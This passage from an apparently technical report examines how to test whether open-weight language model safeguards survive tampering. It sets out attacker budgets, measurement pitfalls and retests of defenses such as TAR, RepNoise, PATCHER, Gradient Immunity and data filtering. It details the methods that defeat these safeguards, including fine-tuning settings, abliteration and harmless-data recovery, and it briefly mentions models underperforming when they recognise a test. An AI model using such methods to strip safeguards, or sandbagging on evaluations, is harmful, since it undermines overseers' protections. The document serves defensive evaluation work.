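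For a small model, such an attacker wouldn't need the published weights. O'Brien and colleagues put the full training of one of their models at about 15,600 chip-hours, or $43,000 at the lower price. Someone with that much money and the necessary skill could train an equivalent model on unfiltered data. The cost of building an equivalent model is a sensible upper limit for a durability test, because beyond it the safeguard no longer protects anything.

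#### Larger models

The same formula can make attacks on very large models look easier than they are. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token, so training on 300 million tokens would take about 51 chip-hours and cost roughly $140 at the lower price. But the attacker has to hold all 975 billion parameters in memory. At the usual two bytes each, they take up almost 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the attacker would need at least 25 of them just to store the weights, and would have to know how to divide the training among them. For a model this large, hardware and expertise are bigger obstacles than the computing bill, so a budget in dollars alone would be misleading.

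### Which attacker should the test imitate?

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups by skill and resources, but they don't assign budgets to the groups. The budgets in the last column of the table are this report's proposals, based on the prices above.

| Actor | Resources in the framework | Possible test budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools; no changes to the weights | A few hours and no training |
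| Skilled developers | One machine, with public tools for LoRA, fine-tuning and model editing | About $1,000 of computing, public data and a week of work |
| Professional teams | The engineering skill for full fine-tuning, model editing and building agents | $10,000 to $100,000 of computing, purpose-made data and several weeks |
| Well-resourced actors | Expertise, proprietary data, and money and computing comparable to a developer's | $1 million or more of computing, specialist data and several months |

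For a model of 6.9 billion parameters, $1,000 pays for about 40 attacks of 300 million tokens each. TamperBench runs as many trials of each of its main attacks, but with far less training in each trial. A test at the level of a skilled developer can therefore be thorough if the model is small. The whole search would take about 2% of the computing used to train the model, so a small developer should be able to afford it.

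Attackers at the higher levels are harder to imitate. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker at the highest level and drew on in-house specialists and data that few outside testers could match. At the two highest levels, people and data are likely to cost more than chips. A standard should therefore specify who carried out the attack, what data they had, and how much computing they used.

### One modified copy is enough

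Basing the test budget on how much a typical attacker can spend gives the wrong answer for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between the groups more important than any one group, because one team's modified copy can serve everyone.

Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $50,000. Once one team has paid this and published its modified version, everyone else only has to find, download and run it.

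This can happen even if very few capable people want to publish. If 1,000 teams could do the work and each has an independent chance of 1 in 200 of doing it and sharing the result, the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

These numbers are invented, and real decisions to publish aren't independent. But a tester who wants to know how long a safeguard will protect the public needs to consider the most capable people who might share a modified copy, and the average attacker's budget hardly matters.

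This argument is strongest for refusals, since people already share thousands of models without them. It is weaker for a model trained on specialist weapons data. A government or criminal group might spend heavily on such a model and keep it private, since publishing it would give away an advantage and attract attention. A standard could reasonably assume that a method of removing refusals will soon be available to everyone, but that many attackers would still have to train dangerous skills into a model themselves.

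### Costs over the model's lifetime

Published weights remain available for years, so an attack budget that seems generous at release may be too small later. People usually explain this by saying that computing gets cheaper, but the rent for AI chips rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the rental price of an H100 had risen 35% since January, while the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts the increase at 54%. Both cite Ornn Data figures by way of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

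According to iXBT, the H100 fell to about 23% below its January price in the first quarter before recovering, so an attacker who rented at the low point would have paid half as much as one who rented after the 54% rise. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives the price of the newer B300 as $4.55 an hour in late 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 shortly afterwards. An attacker who isn't in a hurry can wait for prices to fall, so if a model stays available for five years, the lowest price in that period matters more than the price at release.

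Rent is also only part of the cost. Newer chips may do more work for each dollar. Researchers find attacks that need less training, and people publish datasets, settings and programs that others can use without much skill. The program that automated abliteration, for example, made that attack easier regardless of the price of chips.

A developer can allow for this by testing a larger budget than today's attackers are likely to have. If a given attack costs B dollars today and its total cost halves every h years, then protecting against the same spending for L years requires a test budget of:

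B × 2^(L/h)

For B = $1,000 and a period of six years, this is $8,000 if costs halve every two years and $64,000 if they halve every year. Nobody knows h in advance, and it may differ between kinds of attack. The allowance can be smaller if the period is short because better open models will soon replace this one. A developer who makes that argument should say which models it expects to replace its own and when, since a delay would keep the old model in use for longer.

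This allowance overlaps with the points a developer might subtract from its threshold for later improvements in attacks. If the tester has already run the $64,000 attack, also subtracting points for cheaper computing would count the same risk twice. Running the larger attack is better if the developer can afford it, because it replaces a guess about the future with a measurement. The developer would still need to subtract some points for methods that nobody has invented yet.

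## How is a successful attack measured?

An attack produces a modified copy of the model, and the tester then has to decide whether that copy is dangerous. Studies often use "harmful" for three different things. Compliance is how often the model attempts a harmful request instead of refusing. Accuracy is how much of the harmful content is correct. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have.

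When someone asks a modified model why a dangerous laboratory procedure keeps failing, the model may comply with a confident answer that is inaccurate. Even an accurate answer gives no uplift if it is also in a textbook the person already owns.

### What each kind of test captures

The StrongREJECT score, which both TamperBench and Zloczower and colleagues used, mostly measures compliance. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model grade each answer by this formula:

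score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague answer therefore scores low even if the model didn't refuse. But the formula has no separate term for accuracy, so a detailed, plausible but wrong answer can score close to 1.

Souly and colleagues also chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The answers are therefore easy to grade and safe to publish, but a model could get full marks without giving an attacker any information that was hard to find.

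Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP measure accuracy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, although the questions cover only precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since picking the right answer out of four is much easier than planning or troubleshooting a project.

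Expert-written tasks, such as those in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, come closer to the real work, but they are expensive to write, so there are few. If each of TroubleshootingBench's 52 protocols counts once, a score of 26% has a standard error of about 6 points. Such tasks also measure the model working alone, whereas a novice using it may misunderstand a correct answer or fail to carry it out.

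Only human trials measure uplift directly. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how many in each group complete the task. Researchers can't have participants build a weapon, so they assign a harmless task that needs similar skills, and the result's relevance depends on how closely that task matches the real one. They also need about 200 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

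Testers can't run such a trial on hundreds of modified copies. It makes more sense to measure compliance and accuracy on all of them, give the expert tasks to the few most dangerous, and reserve human trials for copies that score close to the threshold.

### The utility constraint

An attack can make a model more compliant and less competent at the same time. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts that got past a model's refusals also tended to reduce its abilities, even though prompts don't change the weights. The table shows an invented case in which an attacker has made three copies of a model.

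| Version | Harmful requests attempted, out of 100 | General ability (%) | Correct, usable answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| Copy A | 70 | 57 | 45 |
| Copy B | 85 | 50 | 52 |
| Copy C | 99 | 18 | 3 |

A tester who measured only compliance would report copy C as the worst case, though it is nearly useless. The utility constraint excludes it.

Whether a model passes can depend on how much ability a copy is allowed to lose. If the limit is 10% of the original's ability, as in TamperBench, a copy must score at least 54, and only copy A counts. If the limit is 20%, the minimum score is 48, and copy B counts too. If the standard allows at most 50 usable answers, the model passes with the 10% limit but fails with the 20% limit.

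A tight limit favors the developer because it disqualifies more attacks. Whoever writes the standard should set the limit before anyone has seen the scores. The tester should also publish the worst result under a looser limit and with no limit, so that readers can see whether the pass depends on the limit chosen.

Hossain and colleagues describe the constraint as a practical guard against overfitting to the safety metric, and accept that a successful attack may not always have to meet it. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro alone. In their experiments, when that score fell by at least 10%, the scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is therefore a decent stand-in for general ability, but it is less suitable for judging an attack with one narrow purpose, since someone who wants help with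 biology won't care if the model gets worse at history and law.

For this reason, the constraint should be used with tests of compliance. If the tester can count correct, usable answers, as in the last column, that count already excludes the damaged copy C. Applying the constraint anyway could exclude a specialist copy that is worse at most subjects but better at the dangerous one.

When test sets are small, chance can also easily decide which attacks count. The TAR-protected model in TamperBench scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, so under a 10% limit it could lose only 1.8 points. With 560 questions, the standard error of that score is about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the allowed loss.

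### Two safeguards, retested

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* how much the details of a test can matter. They retested two safeguards whose inventors had reported strong results. The retests used the inventors' published models and considered only fine-tuning attacks, which the inventors had claimed their safeguards could resist.

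One safeguard was RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful requests into random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The other was the version of TAR that suppresses knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Its inventors had tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

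| What Qi and colleagues changed | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed, TAR | WMDP biology score near 25% after two attacks and about 45% after a third | Over 60% in the best of five runs, for all three attacks |
| Random seed, RepNoise | Low harm scores | At two of three learning rates, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the unprotected model |
| Training software, RepNoise | Harmfulness varied widely between runs | As vulnerable as the unprotected model |
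| Prompt format, first TAR model | About 25%, the same as guessing | Over 45% |
| Harmless training data, both | Not the inventors' main test | Largely restored the harmful answers or the biology score |

The seed controls the random choices in a run, here the order of the training examples. The inventors' published figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues got, so the original results were genuine, but each came from a single run. If an attack works in 30% of runs, a tester who runs it once will miss it 70% of the time. Five runs reduce the chance of missing it to 17%, and ten reduce it to 3%.

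Fine-tuning RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples brought back much of its harmful behavior, and TAR recovered its biology score after training on the harmless material it was supposed to remember. Neither model should have learned the missing content from this data, so most of it must have stayed in the weights.

Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks on TAR had failed. The first training steps produced very large updates, which probably damaged the model. Raising the learning rate gradually over 100 steps and later lowering it made the attack reliable.

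#### The inventors' answer

A revised version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the data. It traced the earlier result to a software library that had replaced the chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks had used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training.

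They maintain that TAR holds for 500 steps whatever the order. This is consistent with the results of Che and colleagues, whose attacks on TAR lasted at most 16 steps and recovered little. The remaining claim covers a tenth as many steps as the original, but it is still a claim of some durability.

The inventors also found biology text in the data meant to preserve TAR's harmless knowledge. They removed it and trained a second model, whose score no longer rose with the new prompt format. However, this model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. The preprint *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that the second model scored 55% on MMLU, compared with 66% for the unprotected model, and 5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 74%. A tester who relied on MMLU would have missed the much larger loss in mathematics.

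Later studies support the general warning. The fifteen-defense survey and repeat attacks by Zloczower and colleagues showed the same weakness in other safeguards. Hossain and colleagues trained TAR into three models to protect refusals and searched properly over attack settings. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

### False passes

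A false pass is a test result that makes a dangerous model look acceptable. The most common cause is probably too little searching for a strong attack. The single abliteration setting that Kuo and colleagues chose in advance succeeded on 84% of AdvBench requests against SEAM, but a setting picked at random succeeded on only 4%.

Poor attack data can have the same effect. If the examples are repetitive, badly formatted or about the wrong subject, the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. As a control, testers can run the same attack on an unprotected model. If it does little there too, the attack is weak, and its failure is not evidence that the safeguard works.

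Prompt format can hide knowledge that the model has kept or recovered. WMDP scoring usually uses only the answer letter that the model gives the highest probability as its next word. In the chat format, the first TAR model tended to reply in sentences rather than with a letter, and its knowledge showed only when people or GPT-4o read the whole reply and noted which option it had chosen. Testers should therefore try more than one format and read some of the answers.

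Asking each question only once can also give misleading results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. Three may be enough to describe typical behavior, but an attacker running the model at home can ask a hundred times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. The stricter grader counted no successes with one answer per request, but with 100 answers it counted at least one success for half of the requests.

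An average over many attacks can hide the ones that succeed. Qi and colleagues point out that the main TAR results average 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA, although LoRA was known to defeat the safeguard. Suppose two attacks restore a score of 65% and the other 26 leave it at 25%. The average is 28%, which makes the defense look successful.

Finally, a model may recognize a test and perform below its real ability. A tester with the weights can briefly train a copy on a few dozen similar questions, rewarding correct answers. That is too few to teach a whole subject, so a much higher score on new questions suggests that the model already had the ability. Testers can also rewrite some questions as the untidy messages a real user would send, to make the test harder to recognize. Neither method can rule out that the model is still underperforming.

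### False alarms

Measurement errors can also make a harmless model look dangerous. This can happen when an attack trains the model on material too close to the test. If an attack raises a model's score from 40 to 60 on an existing biology test but only from 40 to 42 on newly written questions of the same difficulty, most of the apparent gain is memorization.

Testers should still train the model on the same kind of task, since a real attacker would, but they should keep the test questions and close copies of them out of the training data. The test itself can also be faulty, as the early version of ProtocolQA was.

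Another cause is a grader that gives high scores to fluent nonsense. Souly and colleagues compared automatic graders with the median rating of five human labelers on 1,361 answers. A program that only looked for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The StrongREJECT grader's average error was only 0.01, because its overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled out. Ignoring direction, its error was 0.08 on a typical answer but 0.20 on the answers that humans considered at least partly harmful, which are the ones a release decision depends on.

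Nguyen and colleagues show that two grading methods can give very different success rates for the same attack. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the answers back into English. The measured success rate was 96% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, because the model had treated the prompt as a translation exercise.

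The stricter grader may make mistakes of its own, since Nguyen and colleagues had no human ratings to check it against. Repeated attempts make such mistakes more serious. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of useless answers, and each mistake is independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 useless answers is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Repeated sampling prevents false passes but can cause false alarms. A subject expert should therefore read the answers behind any result that would change the release decision.

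### What the tester should publish

Qi and colleagues recommend repeating experiments with different seeds, using several measures, and stating exactly which modifications a safeguard is supposed to withstand. For a release standard, an outsider would need at least the following to check the result:

- The seeds and the number of repeats for each attack. Reports should give the worst run as well as the average, because an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best copy.
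- An interval for every score. A copy that answers none of 50 harmful requests might still answer up to about 6% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level.
- The full set of runs, including failed and excluded ones, with harm and ability scores for each. METR asked OpenAI to show how scores in both biology and cybersecurity changed with more attempts, and OpenAI published this for one test.
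- The selection rule, written before the runs begin. It should state the permitted loss of ability, the number of answers per question, and how the tester picks the worst copy.
- The grader's version and instructions, and how often it agreed with human experts on a sample of these answers.
- A final score on held-out questions, meaning questions that nobody used to train the copies or choose among them.

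The highest of many measured scores tends to be too high, because picking it favors copies that were lucky in measurement. Suppose 40 copies all have a true score of 50, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The highest measured score will be about 54 on average. Testing the chosen copy again on new questions removes this bias. Any real advantage the copy gained from a lucky training run will remain, as it should, because an attacker would have that advantage too.

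## Can any safeguard pass?

Even if a standard gets all of this measurement right, there may be no safeguard good enough to pass it. A durability criterion would then bar the open release of every model that is dangerous without its safeguards, and those are likely to be the most capable models.

For refusals, the evidence so far is discouraging. Longer training wore down nearly all the defenses that Zloczower and colleagues tested, and abliteration got past others without any training. These failures are largely due to how the defenses work.

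### Three ways to harden a finished model

The simplest approach is to make refusals insensitive to small changes in the weights. Let L(θ) be a loss that is low when a model with weights θ refuses harmful requests. An attack moves the weights by some amount δ, and if δ is small:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + δ·∇L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

Here ∇L and H are the slope and curvature of the loss at the released weights. The developer tries to keep both small in the directions harmful training is likely to take, so that a short attack hardly affects the model's refusals. But the approximation holds only near the released weights.

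TAR, the defense that Qi and colleagues retested, rehearses a longer attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the settings of its official recipe for refusals, which works roughly like this:

1. The developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 64 steps.
2. Every four steps, the developer measures how strongly the attacked copy still prefers refusing to complying, and works out which change to the original weights would strengthen that preference.
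3. The developer applies this change to the original model, along with a correction that preserves its general ability, and discards the copy.
4. The cycle starts again from the updated model. The recipe uses three simulated attackers with different learning rates.

If A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, the developer is minimizing:

4 × (loss of refusals at A(θ)) + (loss of general ability at θ)

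The protection therefore depends on how closely A resembles the real attack. Each update to the defense also needs a new simulated attack, so long simulations require a lot of compute. Simulating 10,000 steps instead of 64 would take about 156 times as much attack training.

A third group of defenses, including SEAM and CTRAP, lets the attacker bring back harmful answers but is designed to make the resulting model useless. Suppose g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and u is the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. A small step of harmful training with learning rate η changes the ordinary loss by about −η(u·g). If the developer makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, u·g is negative, and each harmful step makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

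This safeguard works best against someone who trains only on harmful examples. A real attacker wants a working model and can include ordinary examples too. For small training steps, some mixture of the two will reduce the loss on both unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

### PATCHER

PATCHER, the method that *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* proposes, makes longer rehearsals affordable by reusing them. The developer attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps and records the total change in its weights, δ. The developer then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimize:

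½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ)

The model thus learns to refuse both with its current weights and with the recorded attack added to them. Fifteen rounds, each with a new attack, take 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The researchers also derive a limit on the error that comes from rehearsing a shorter attack than the real one. If both attacks use the same small learning rate η, the relative error in the direction of the defender's training is at most about:

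η × [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)]

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and rehearsed attacks. M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the attacker's and defender's losses curve, and G is an upper bound on the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. A longer rehearsal shrinks the second term. The first term grows with the length of the real attack, whatever the developer does, so the guarantee weakens as the attacker keeps training.

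The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The attacker fine-tuned every weight for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. This is closer to training on a contaminated dataset than to an all-out attack. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on three sets of requests.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 51 | 21 |
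| Learning rate 5 times higher | 80 | 64 |
| Learning rate 10 times higher | 70 | 59 |
| Different optimizer (RMSProp) | 56 | 45 |
| Large LoRA, learning rate 5 times higher | 74 | 63 |
| Training to prefer harmful answers, then fine-tuning | 47 | 45 |

PATCHER does well against the standard attack and also helps on a larger model, Llama-3-8B, where the average rate of harmful answers falls from 77% to 46%. But raising only the attack's learning rate tripled the rate of harmful answers on the small model. PATCHER's simulated attacker had always trained at the lower learning rate. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and suggest training against more varied simulated attackers, as TAR does.

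The size of the improvement also depends on the grader, which was Qwen3-Max for the figures above. When the researchers graded the standard attack with four other language models, ordinary safety training did much better, with average harmful-answer rates of 14% to 22%. PATCHER still had the lowest rate under every grader, but it reduced harmful answers by only about a quarter, compared with well over half under Qwen3-Max.

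TAR scored worse than ordinary safety training in these tests, but the comparison may be unfair to it because the researchers shortened its outer training to 250 updates to match the amount of training compute used for the other methods.

### Gradient Immunity

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to stop the model from learning from harmful examples at all. They add a fixed component after the model's last layer that leaves answers unchanged but can block the training signal traveling back from them.

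To build it, the developer runs harmful examples through the model and collects the internal vectors h that they produce. The developer then looks for directions in which those vectors have almost no component, and stores these directions in a matrix W. For each new training example, the component calculates:

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

If r(h) is at or below a threshold, the example resembles the known harmful ones and the component sets its gradient to zero. Otherwise, training proceeds normally.

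The researchers tested Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with about 100 harmful training examples per attack, and let the attacker train only the last five layers. Without a safeguard, the rate of harmful answers rose to between 21.5% and 78%, depending on the model and the data. With the safeguard component, the rate did not change from its level before the attack, which was between 1% and 7%.

The match was exact because the developer had set the threshold so that the component blocked every harmful example in a reference set, and the attacker's data came from that set. All the gradients were therefore zero, and the five layers learned nothing. The experiment shows only that the component can block examples the developer already has, and a real attacker may bring different ones. Unfamiliar harmful examples did tend to have lower values of r(h) than safe ones, which is some evidence that the blocking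 extends to them.

It also blocks legitimate training. On the hardest data set, it blocked 21% of safe examples on the Qwen model and 31% on the Llama model. In another experiment, the researchers trained the protected Qwen model on harmless but unfamiliar data at a high learning rate. By the end, the share of harmful examples blocked had dropped from 100% to zero.

#### Which attackers does it leave out?

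Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected component. They argue that such attacks require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They call this a "partially protected open-weight" release. They suggest freezing or encrypting the component, or merging it with neighboring parts of the model, but their work on merging is preliminary.

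For a model that anyone can download, run and modify, these exclusions leave out the attackers who matter most. The component's two halves cancel each other out when the model answers a question, so a copy with both halves removed should work just as well. If the provider prevents removal by keeping part of the model encrypted or under its own control, users no longer have all the parameters in a form they can change. Such a release may be sensible, but it isn't open-weight in the sense used here. A standard should assess it separately and test the protection against removal as well as the model.

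### Deep Ignorance

Data filtering avoids some of these problems because the model learns less of the hazardous knowledge an attacker would try to recover. In the most thorough test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text.

The researchers had a language model extract the filter's list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. The classifier was trained on 198,184 labeled documents. Although filtering required few arithmetic operations, it occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half. That is some 2,900 chip-hours, nearly a fifth of the chip time needed to train one model, though a developer can reuse the filtered data.

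Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion contained more specialist and instructional text. The strict filter removed 9.4% of the documents in this final stage, and a milder version that used the classifier removed 5.0%. The researchers replaced the removed text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the WMDP biology questions, only a few points above the 46% scored by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two harder versions of the test. One kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options.

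Researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. They also tried a version strengthened by simulated attacks on the model's internal activity.

| Test | Filtered models | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Separately scored answers, no attack | No better than chance | Slightly worse protection |
| Multiple choice, no attack | Less knowledge than the unfiltered model | Slightly better protection |
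| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text | No change | Quickly failed |
| Relevant passage in the prompt | Little protection | Good protection when added to filtering |
| Fine-tuning plus a relevant passage | Failed | Failed, even when combined with filtering |

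The fine-tuning result combines four attacks, two that used LoRA and two that changed all the weights. The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except one. In that test, an attack on the models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far. The attack didn't work when the researchers scored the answers separately, so they suspect it taught the models test-taking tricks.

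Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated ability. The tests covered 53 subjects outside the filtered area, along with common sense and reading comprehension. High-school and college biology had a separate test because a filter that removes too much is likely to cause losses there. A developer who wants to publish a model for biologists would need to test biology well beyond that level.

#### Is 300 million tokens enough?

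The computing for that attack cost between $24 and $120 at the rental prices given earlier. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps isn't many, because someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They expect finding good training data to be the attacker's main difficulty. Creating the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000, and the researchers think collecting suitable material might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

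This is a reasonable argument for filtering, but the protection lasts only until somebody publishes a good collection.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their own models, and results can change a lot when outsiders repeat the attacks, as happened with TAR. O'Brien's team released the models and code, so others can check the result. The models had no chat training and were much less capable overall than the best open models of the same size.

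#### Hazardous text in the prompt

The finding that filtered models can still use hazardous text in the prompt comes from a test of 1,000 questions. A language model wrote the questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and each prompt included the relevant abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with a search tool could read the same material directly, so the model may add little. This argument is fair when the answer is in a single paragraph, as it was in their test. It is less convincing when someone needs help combining many papers or applying them to a problem that none of them covers. A more capable model would probably be better at both tasks, so the weakness could grow with scale even if the filter works perfectly.

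Adding inaccurate biology documents to the training data didn't stop determined fine-tuning either. It did no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Newer tests of filtering

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models trained on protein sequences rather than text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the decline tended to be greater in larger models. Encouragingly, this suggests that filtering may not weaken with size. But frontier language models are far larger, and proteins fall into much neater categories than web pages do.

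*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains a model on filtered data and also repeatedly reverses the usual training update on medical text, which makes the model worse at predicting it. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one protected by filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, an attacker would need more than 6 billion tokens. The computing would still cost only about $500 to $2,400, but that much specialist text would be hard to find, and repeating a smaller collection might not work as well. This extrapolation is not yet reliable, because the model was small and Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The approach looks promising mainly because the trade-off between resistance and other abilities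 improved as their models got larger.

### Why halving the data did so little

These results can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a model trained on the full share of biology data, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose a hazardous fact appears in 20 training documents. Removing half of them at random leaves about 10, which may be plenty to learn from, while a filter that catches 95% of them leaves one on average.

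The effect of filtering depends on how many documents remain on each hazardous fact, and the total amount of biology data is a poor measure of that. A developer can halve its biology data and leave almost every hazardous fact in place, or remove much less text and eliminate some of those facts entirely. A standard shouldn't give credit for "reduced" or "filtered" data without an estimate of how much hazardous material the filter missed.

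### What filtering can keep out

Filtering works best for specialized knowledge that a model can't easily infer and that appears in a small, recognizable part of the training data. Much of the technical detail behind biological weapons fits this description. The developer can identify the relevant papers, and removing them affects most users little.

Filtering works less well for general tendencies, such as being abusive or willing to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to attack than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that these behaviors don't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick up rudeness or obedience from almost any text, and a few examples are enough to bring it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems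 more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

Coding is probably the hardest case. The ability to find a security flaw comes largely from understanding how programs work, so a developer can't remove it without damaging a skill many people want. Filtering out attack manuals and working exploits may still help against unskilled users. But a strong programming model could work out many of the missing techniques, and an attacker could strengthen it by training it on practice tasks instead of documents.

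A durability criterion will therefore be much harder to meet for some risks than for others. None of the safeguards described so far has passed a test at the $1,000 computing budget proposed earlier for a skilled developer. Filtering might pass for biology if the standard also limits how much specialist data the attacker has, but no comparable candidate exists for hacking.

Lowering the attack budget until some model passes would answer the objection that developers will ignore a standard they can't meet, but an attacker could then invalidate the certificate for the price of a dinner. Developers can still pass by showing that the model isn't dangerous even after a strong attack, and filtering the training data can help with this for biology. For a model with advanced hacking skills, the case for release has to rest on how capable the model is once its safeguards are removed, and on how much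 it adds to what attackers can already download.

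## Do tested attacks bound untested ones?

If the case for releasing a model depends on what it can do without its safeguards, the developer needs to estimate the most an attacker could get out of the weights. Testers can measure only the attacks they run, but an attacker could use any other, including one invented after release.

The worst-case capability W(B) is the highest score that any attack within budget B can reach. If M is the highest score in a suite of such attacks, then, leaving measurement error aside:

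M ≤ W(B)

The highest score in part of a set can't exceed the highest score in the whole set, so M is a lower bound on W(B). If M is above the threshold T, W(B) is too, and further testing can't change that. If M is below T, W(B) may be above or below it. The invented candidate that scored 58 against a threshold of 65 might have a true worst case of 59 or 80, and the test result would be the same.

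*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry. One working attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### The claim of an upper bound

Tse and colleagues recommend simulating tampering attacks before release, partly because this provides "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behavior, whereas tests that only use prompts give a lower bound. For a model with public weights, this can't be right as stated. If a simulated attack reaches 58, attackers can reach at least 58. A stronger simulation usefully raises that lower bound, but it doesn't limit what other attacks can do.

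A narrower claim could still be true. If fine-tuning usually gets more out of a model than prompting does, a fine-tuning score would be a rough upper limit on what a new prompt could achieve. Che and colleagues, the only source the framework cites for its claim, tested this.

A pass would give an upper bound on weight attacks as well if three premises held:

- The suite contains an attack at least as strong as any other within the budget.
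- Results level off as the attacker's effort grows, so a larger budget changes little.
- Methods that people invent later get no more out of the same budget.

### Is the strongest attack in the suite?

Che and colleagues saved a model at eight stages of each of their eight unlearning methods and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65. They treated their five prompting attacks as stand-ins for unforeseen attacks. On each model, they compared the best prompting attack with the better of two fine-tuning attacks, one using LoRA and one changing all the weights. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models.

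A harder test used a prompting attack that the UK AI Security Institute keeps private. Only the co-authors from the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, so a tester who had treated the fine-tuning result as an upper limit would have been wrong about the other five.

The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had not been through unlearning, is another exception. The best prompting attack raised its score on the WMDP biology questions to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. The gap is small, but with these exceptions the upper limit is only a rule of thumb, and it is based on versions of a single model. The 65 versions also aren't independent tests, since each method produced eight of them.

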